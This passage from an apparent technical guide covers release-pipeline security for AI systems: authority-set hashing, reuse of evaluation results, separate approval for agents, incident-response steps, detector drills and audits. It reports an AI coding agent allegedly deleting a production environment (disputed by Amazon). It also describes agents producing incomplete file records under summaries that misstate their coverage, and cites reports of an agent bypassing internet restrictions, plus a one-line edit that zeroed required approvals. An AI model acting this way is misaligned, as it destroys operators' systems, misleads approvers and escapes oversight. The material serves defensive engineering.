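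If the reviewer approved the authority set, they would have had to approve it again after about one commit in ten. That is 542 times, roughly twice the 246 needed if they approved only the workflow file.

In the most worrying demonstration, Hossen changed a gate's own rules by editing one line of a settings file in a local copy of one repository. The edit lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. The approved policy file didn't change, so a check of its hash passed.

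A coding agent that has read the repository can list the files in the authority set, but it may miss some. In June 2026 Hossen tested two agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code. They computed the hash correctly in 61 of 62 records, and 59 records covered every required file. But 16 attempts at one Terraform deployment produced five different sets of files, and two attempts left out all the Terraform files. Those two records had valid hashes and looked like the others. Hossen therefore recommends that the gate compute the hash itself and take the list from a source it can check, such as Terraform's own record of its inputs or a reviewed list in the repository.

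The authority set covers only files in the repository. Base images, downloaded packages and settings stored elsewhere can change too, so the team still needs the input digest.

### Test results that describe an older model

AI teams have a further reason to worry about old evidence. Evaluating a model can be expensive, so they often reuse earlier results when a change seems unrelated. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set out when a gate should accept a reused result. All of these must hold:

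- a signer whom the policy authorises for this test has signed the result;
- the rules for the test are the ones now in force;
- the result is for the same intended use and setting;
- every declared dependency of the test, such as the dataset or the model, has the same digest as in the release;
- the result is no older than the policy allows;
- the test passed.

A gate with these rules and two simpler gates were tested against nine faults and manipulations. In one of the nine, the model team signed its own robustness test. In another, somebody submitted a high-risk system as low-risk.

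| Gate | Stopped, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| accepts the release if every scheduled test passed | 1 |
| accepts the release if every mandatory test has a signed pass and the release names the current policy | 3 |
| applies all the conditions above | 8 |

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla wrote the scenarios as well as the gate, so the 8 shouldn't be read as a detection rate. The failure is more informative. The fairness test in that scenario depended on a definition of the groups to compare, but nobody had declared this dependency. When the definition changed, all three gates still accepted the old result.

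The rest of the paper measures how common such gaps are. Data Version Control (DVC) is a tool that splits a machine-learning pipeline into stages and reruns a stage only if one of its declared dependencies has changed. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 commits from 714 public DVC pipelines. Reusing results avoided 83.4% of the stage runs. In 3.3% of the commits, however, DVC would have reused a stage's old result even though the stage's code or settings had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines.

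Many of these changes did no harm. In a sample of 40 cases checked by hand, 36 involved a real undeclared dependency, but only 14 of the changes could plausibly have altered the result. One of the 14 was a rewritten system prompt for AI agents in a benchmark. By this estimate, roughly 1.2% of commits reused a result that was probably wrong. Evaluation stages, whose results a gate would rely on, had the highest rate of outdated reuse.

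Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also ran their gate over most of these histories. It released all 1,237 commits in which the replay had found an outdated result. This is unsurprising, because the gate can compare only declared dependencies.

A public example is the pipeline that estimates residential property values for tax purposes in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its developers changed one line in the script that evaluates the estimates. The script wasn't a declared dependency, so DVC would have kept the old evaluation. The replay found reuse of outdated results in 83 of the 264 commits before the developers declared their scripts as dependencies that August, and in none of the 141 commits afterwards.

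A program can make the same repair by finding the code that each stage imports and adding it to the declarations. Across all the pipelines, this cut outdated reuse from 3.3% to 0.4% of commits, while the share of stages that had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. Rerunning every stage whenever an undeclared file changed was about as safe, but it required running 54.7% of stages.

Random checks worked less well. If a team repeats a share ρ of its reused tests, a faulty declaration that matters in n releases escapes notice with probability

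(1 − ρ)ⁿ.

With ρ = 10% and n = 20, the chance of missing the fault is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so the team would probably find it eventually. But new gaps kept appearing as developers added files. In the replay, checking 10% of reused stages and repairing each gap found this way reduced the number of commits with outdated reuse by at most 22%.

Public DVC pipelines include many student and personal projects, and most commits are never released. The rates could be higher or lower in a company.

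### Kiro, and a separate approval for agents

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), as summarised in LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026). In December 2025, Amazon's agent Kiro allegedly chose to fix a problem by deleting an environment and recreating it, which interrupted a service for about 13 hours. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* notes that the account rests on four sources, one of whom said that engineers had let the agent work without intervention. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tools reportedly had operator-level permissions, and their changes did not require anyone else's review.

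Amazon disputes much of this. It attributes the December interruption to user error, a role with the wrong permissions, and says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers inquired about it. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower claim from Amazon, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

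The two accounts differ on whether the agent was to blame, but they agree that the permissions were too broad and that Amazon afterwards added mandatory peer review for production access. Both points would matter just as much if a person had typed the command.

A gate that checks only artifacts probably wouldn't have helped, because deleting an environment doesn't deploy a new artifact. A company that gives agents access to production also has to require approval for commands that delete or replace things.

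Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. But if the engineer who gave the agent its task also approves the action, only one person has considered it, and she may be checking less carefully after approving many other requests that day. For production, somebody else should give the approval, and the agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to approve its own changes. Under this rule, Carol's agent at the invented company could have prepared its change to the medical instruction overnight, but the new prompt wouldn't have gone live until a colleague approved it in the morning.

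A second person can't review every step an agent takes, so a reasonable division is to let agents build and test freely in places no user can reach, and to require that person's approval for releases, permission changes and deletions. The approver needs to see what will actually happen. Hossen cites Weng's observation that a coding agent writes the description in its own approval request. In Hossen's test, the summaries for the two faulty Terraform records mentioned Terraform, but the records covered no Terraform files. The approval gate should therefore show the exact command and the list of changed files, both of which it can determine without the agent.

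## Responding to an alert and testing the detector

A gate can block an artifact before release, but it can't stop a loop that keeps starting builds or take back an image that users have already downloaded. A team needs a response plan for these cases, and the order of the steps matters.

### Eight steps and their order

The steps below draw on Patka, in *Runbook*, an example procedure for a compromised build pipeline from the security group SEAL.

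1. Hold further deployments, so that the problem can't reach more users.
2. Preserve the logs, because the later steps can overwrite them and an intruder may delete them.
3. Disable the trigger or the agent, so that no new builds start.
4. Revoke every credential that the builds used or could read, because somebody may have copied it.
5. Find every artifact built in the exposure window, which is the period when someone or something could have altered a build.
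6. Return to a known digest from before the window, so that users have working software again.
7. Rebuild from reviewed source, because the restored version lacks the latest fixes.
8. Notify the users who may have received a bad artifact, so that they can protect their own systems.

Runaway automation needs less of this than a suspected intrusion.

| Step | Runaway automation | Suspected intrusion |
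|---|---|---|
| Hold | the affected workflow | every workflow the account could reach |
| Preserve logs | build records and the agent's log | also login records and the build machine |
| Disable | usually ends the incident | the intruder may have another way in |
| Revoke | the agent's token, if its access was too broad | everything the pipeline could read |
| Find artifacts | those from the loop | those built since the intruder could first have got in |
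| Return to a known digest | only if something went live | yes, from before the window |
| Rebuild | rarely needed | yes, on a clean builder |
| Notify | if users were affected | anyone who could have downloaded an artifact |

If the cause is a loop, the engineer can disable the trigger first, since the logs will still be there a minute later. If she can't tell which case applies, she should follow the right-hand column.

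A hold should also block manual approvals, as Patka recommends, because an intruder may control an approver's account. The hold can start broad and be narrowed later. The Apache Software Foundation's *Initial Report on Trivy Security Incident* says that few of the foundation's projects used the Trivy action, yet staff agreed to disable a whole group of third-party actions they had previously allowed. At the invented company, which makes 200 production releases a day, holding everything for three hours would delay about 25 releases. Holding one of the 50 workflows for that long would delay an average of one release at most.

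### Revoking credentials together

The Trivy attack of 19 March 2026 followed an incomplete response to an earlier theft of credentials. The team had disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced the credentials, but Aqua Security later found that some of the old ones still worked. According to GitLab's *Pipeline security lessons from March supply chain incidents* (2026), the attacker captured new tokens before the team had fully revoked the old ones. The official vulnerability entry, which the security company Mondoo reproduces, describes this only as a possibility during a changeover that lasted a few days.

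Suppose a team replaces five credentials, one a day, ending with the one that can read the password store. By the fourth day, an intruder who holds that last credential can read all four replacements. It is safer to revoke all five, confirm that each one fails, and only then issue new ones. The pipeline can't release anything between revocation and replacement, so the team has to put releases on hold first.

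Patka suggests prioritising credentials by how much damage each could do, and lists tokens for the CI service, the cloud and the package registry, along with signing keys. Ranking by potential damage is a sensible way to decide which to revoke first, but responders should issue replacements only after they have revoked every old credential.

Somebody should keep watching even after an attack has been contained. Trivy's team contained the attack on 19 March, but the intruder returned on 22 March, published two more malicious images at about 16:00 UTC, and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public that evening.

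### From the exposure window to the notice

The exposure window should start when the intruder could first have changed a build, even if the first known bad release came much later. Otherwise the team might roll back to an artifact that the intruder had already altered. An early start makes the window large. If an intruder had access to the invented company's pipeline for 18 days, the window would contain

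18 × 2,400 = 43,200 builds

and 3,600 production releases. Nobody can inspect that many by hand, but a program can list their digests, and the gate can withdraw its approval of all of them at once.

The team then uses its digest to deploy the last approved artifact from before the window. If the system prompt or model weights are stored separately, the team has to restore those too, or the old program will run with the new prompt or weights. A rollback can also fail if a newer version has changed the format of the stored data. Patka advises keeping the service paused if the team can't tell clean artifacts from altered ones.

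The rebuild needs a clean builder and a freshly reviewed workflow file as well as a reviewed commit.

A useful notice tells users which versions are affected, the exact times and what to do. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) lists four tags, including "latest", and a window from 18:24 UTC on 19 March to 01:36 UTC on 23 March. It also reports that the images were removed at about 08:00 on the 23rd, so a cautious user would check downloads up to then. Aqua had published its first guidance on 20 March, two days before the last two malicious images appeared, so users who had already followed it needed a second notice.

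Before resuming releases, the team should know how the intruder got in and have dealt with every credential and artifact on its lists. It should also clear the queue, which it can do by cancelling any requests from the loop and releasing the rest gradually. If developers and schedules keep requesting 100 builds an hour during a three-hour hold, 300 builds will be waiting, and starting them together would create a new burst. After an outage, OpenAI said it was adding safeguards so that queued actions can't run in large batches after a long pause.

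### Labelling a rollback

A rollback that rebuilds the old commit can trigger the unchanged-commit alert, because it looks much like an intruder's rebuild in the log. The rebuild from reviewed source can also trigger it.

The detector should stay on during an incident because an intruder may still be active. Instead of turning it off, the team can write a label before the build that lists the incident number, the workflow, the commit, the account that will start the build, the expected input digest and an expiry time. Someone other than the person starting the build should write the label.

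```
on a rebuild alert:
    label = unexpired label for this workflow and commit
    if there is no label:
        review as usual
    else if the account or input digest differs from the label:
        review immediately
    else:
        attach the label and review within a day
```

The label lowers the alert's priority without deleting it. If the rollback build downloads a newer base image, the input digest won't match and somebody will look at the alert straight away. This is useful because the build isn't the version the team meant to restore.

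### Time to alert and time to stop

A team should record two times for every incident. The time to alert runs from the first unapproved build or deployment to the alert. The time to stop runs from the alert until the builds have ended and nobody can obtain the bad artifact.

A single total for response time does not show where the delay occurred. Aqua's timeline puts the start of the Trivy attack at about 17:43 UTC and its identification and containment at about 20:38, nearly three hours later, but gives no separate time for the first alert. The total also depends on when the attack is considered stopped. Aqua says the exposure for the Trivy action ended at 05:40 the next morning, nine hours after the time it gives for containment.

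The second interval can be much the longer one. In OpenAI's report on its incident of 20 September 2026, as summarised in Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the alert came after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours more. A loop that completes one build every 40 seconds, or 90 an hour, would get this far in the same intervals:

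| Interval | Length | Builds completed |
|---|---|---|
| Event to alert | 15 minutes | 22 |
| Alert to human review | 3 minutes | 5 |
| Human review to stop | 2 hours 30 minutes | 225 |

Halving the time to alert would prevent about 11 of these 252 builds, but stopping the loop ten minutes after the review began would prevent 210.

The burst rule sets a minimum for the first interval. In working hours the invented company's threshold is 16 builds in an hour, and the loop's sixteenth build starts 15 × 40 = 600 seconds, or 10 minutes, after its first. At night the threshold is 6, which the loop reaches in 200 seconds. If a daytime alert takes 15 minutes, about five of those minutes are due to something other than the threshold, such as slow log collection.

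Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that a run did not stop automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether anyone should stop it. To avoid delay, the on-call engineer needs written permission to stop a build without asking, and the automatic stop needs regular tests.

An incident log should record the decision made about an alert and the reason for it, because staff sometimes see an alert and decide not to stop anything. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity by agents on 27 June, and on-call staff judged that the evaluation could continue. The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, followed in July. A log with only the time of acknowledgement would make that alert look well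 handled.

Repairs can also take much longer than diagnosis. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage* reports that OpenAI identified the fault within minutes, but the outage lasted three hours.

### Drills with harmless events

A month without alerts can mean that there was nothing to detect or that the detector is broken. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, advises organisations to build incident response into everyday operations, and regular drills are one way to do that.

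Baltman's *Build an automated detection testing framework with GitLab CI/CD and Duo* describes how GitLab tests its own security alerts every week. A program spreads the tests over random times and registers the alerts they should trigger. It then does something suspicious, such as resetting an administrator's password, in a staging environment, which is a copy of the service for testing. An alert counts as a test result only if its time, account and rule match those registered. If an expected alert doesn't arrive, the team gets a message. A dashboard shows how long each alert took.

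Baltman rejects the easier method of inserting fake entries into the monitoring system because it skips the transfer of logs from their source, which is one of the steps most likely to break.

A detector tested once a week at a random time could break just after one test and stay broken for almost two weeks before the next. GitLab's system also keeps matched alerts away from the incident team, so it tests the software but not the team's response. A company therefore needs occasional drills in which the on-call engineer receives the alert without warning and a coordinator who knows about the drill can end it.

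Three harmless events would cover the main controls at the invented company. In the first, a test account rebuilds an old commit by re-running a three-week-old release build of a service that has no users. The build's earlier success, the ability to publish and the new account add up to 7 points, enough for an immediate review. A week later the account would no longer count as new and the score would be only 4, so each drill of this kind needs a new account.

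To simulate a burst, a script requests a build every 40 seconds from a workflow that only prints a line of text. The daytime alert should fire by the sixteenth build. Letting the script run until somebody stops it also allows the team to measure the time to stop, but the script should end by itself after perhaps 100 builds in case nobody does. Afterwards the team removes these builds from the baseline, as it would after a real incident.

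The third event tests the gate with an unsigned container image that does nothing. The test runs on a separate cluster with a copy of the production rules, so if the gate wrongly accepts the image, it starts where no user can reach it. The team should also submit a properly signed image that the gate should accept, because a gate that rejects everything would also reject the unsigned one. GitLab publishes pipeline rules along with deliberate violations for this kind of test, including a package with files that shouldn't be in it.

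### What 17 out of 20 proves

Suppose the company runs 20 seeded events and detects 17, or 85%. The true detection rate could be quite different, because 20 events leave a lot to chance. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval, a range calculated so that about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate if the company repeated the drill many times:

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

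With p = 0.85, n = 20 and z = 1.96, this comes to

(0.946 ± 0.184) ÷ 1.192, or about 64% to 95%.

The detector might miss as few as one event in twenty or more than one in three. If it detects 19 of 20 events in the next drill, that could easily be luck. Even 20 out of 20 would give an interval of 84% to 100% for the detection rate. With 170 detections out of 200, the interval narrows to 79% to 89%. Testing four events a week would produce 200 results in 50 weeks, but the detector will probably have changed by then, so the early results may no longer apply.

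The three misses are more useful than the percentage. Suppose the drill consisted of 8 rebuilds, 6 bursts and 6 unsigned artifacts, and all three misses were rebuilds. The detection rate for rebuilds is 5 out of 8, with an interval of 31% to 86%, which is too wide to show how bad the problem is. But the team can look up those three builds in the log and find out why each raised no alert. A shared cause, such as a missing attempt number, would be worth fixing whatever the true rate is.

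The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. If all three misses happened during one log collection failure, they are closer to one result than three. The interval applies only to events like the seeded ones, which don't include an intruder using the regular release engineer's account.

### What an auditor should ask for

If the team chooses the example, it will probably choose a tidy one. An auditor should pick a digest at random from those running on the production servers and ask the team to trace it back to its approval. For the chatbot image with the digest c81f, she would ask:

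1. Who, or which approved rule, decided to deploy c81f, and when?
2. Which build produced it, and does the provenance name the exact repository on the approved list?
3. Which commit did that build use, and was it on the main branch?
4. Who approved that commit, or an earlier one with the same files, and was it someone other than the author?

She should then ask the approver directly whether he remembers the review. She should treat a system prompt and a file of weights the same way. If a link is missing, the team should get a chance to show the approval from another source.

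One successful trace shows that the records can work. If 20 random artifacts all trace back correctly, up to about 14% of the artifacts in production could still be untraceable, at 95% confidence. If 60 trace back correctly, the limit falls to about 5%. Random traces can also easily miss a single bad release, because a sample of 20 from 200 running artifacts has a 10% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore also have a program compare the digest of every running artifact with the list of approved digests, and watch the program run.

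The auditor should also sample the team's responses to alerts. She can pick a few closed alerts at random, including some the team judged harmless, and read the notes. She can ask for every emergency override with its follow-up, both response times for each incident, and the drill results, including the misses. For a past intrusion, she can ask somebody to try one of the revoked credentials while she watches. If the company sends her the daily hash of its build log, she should check the hashes she received against the log.
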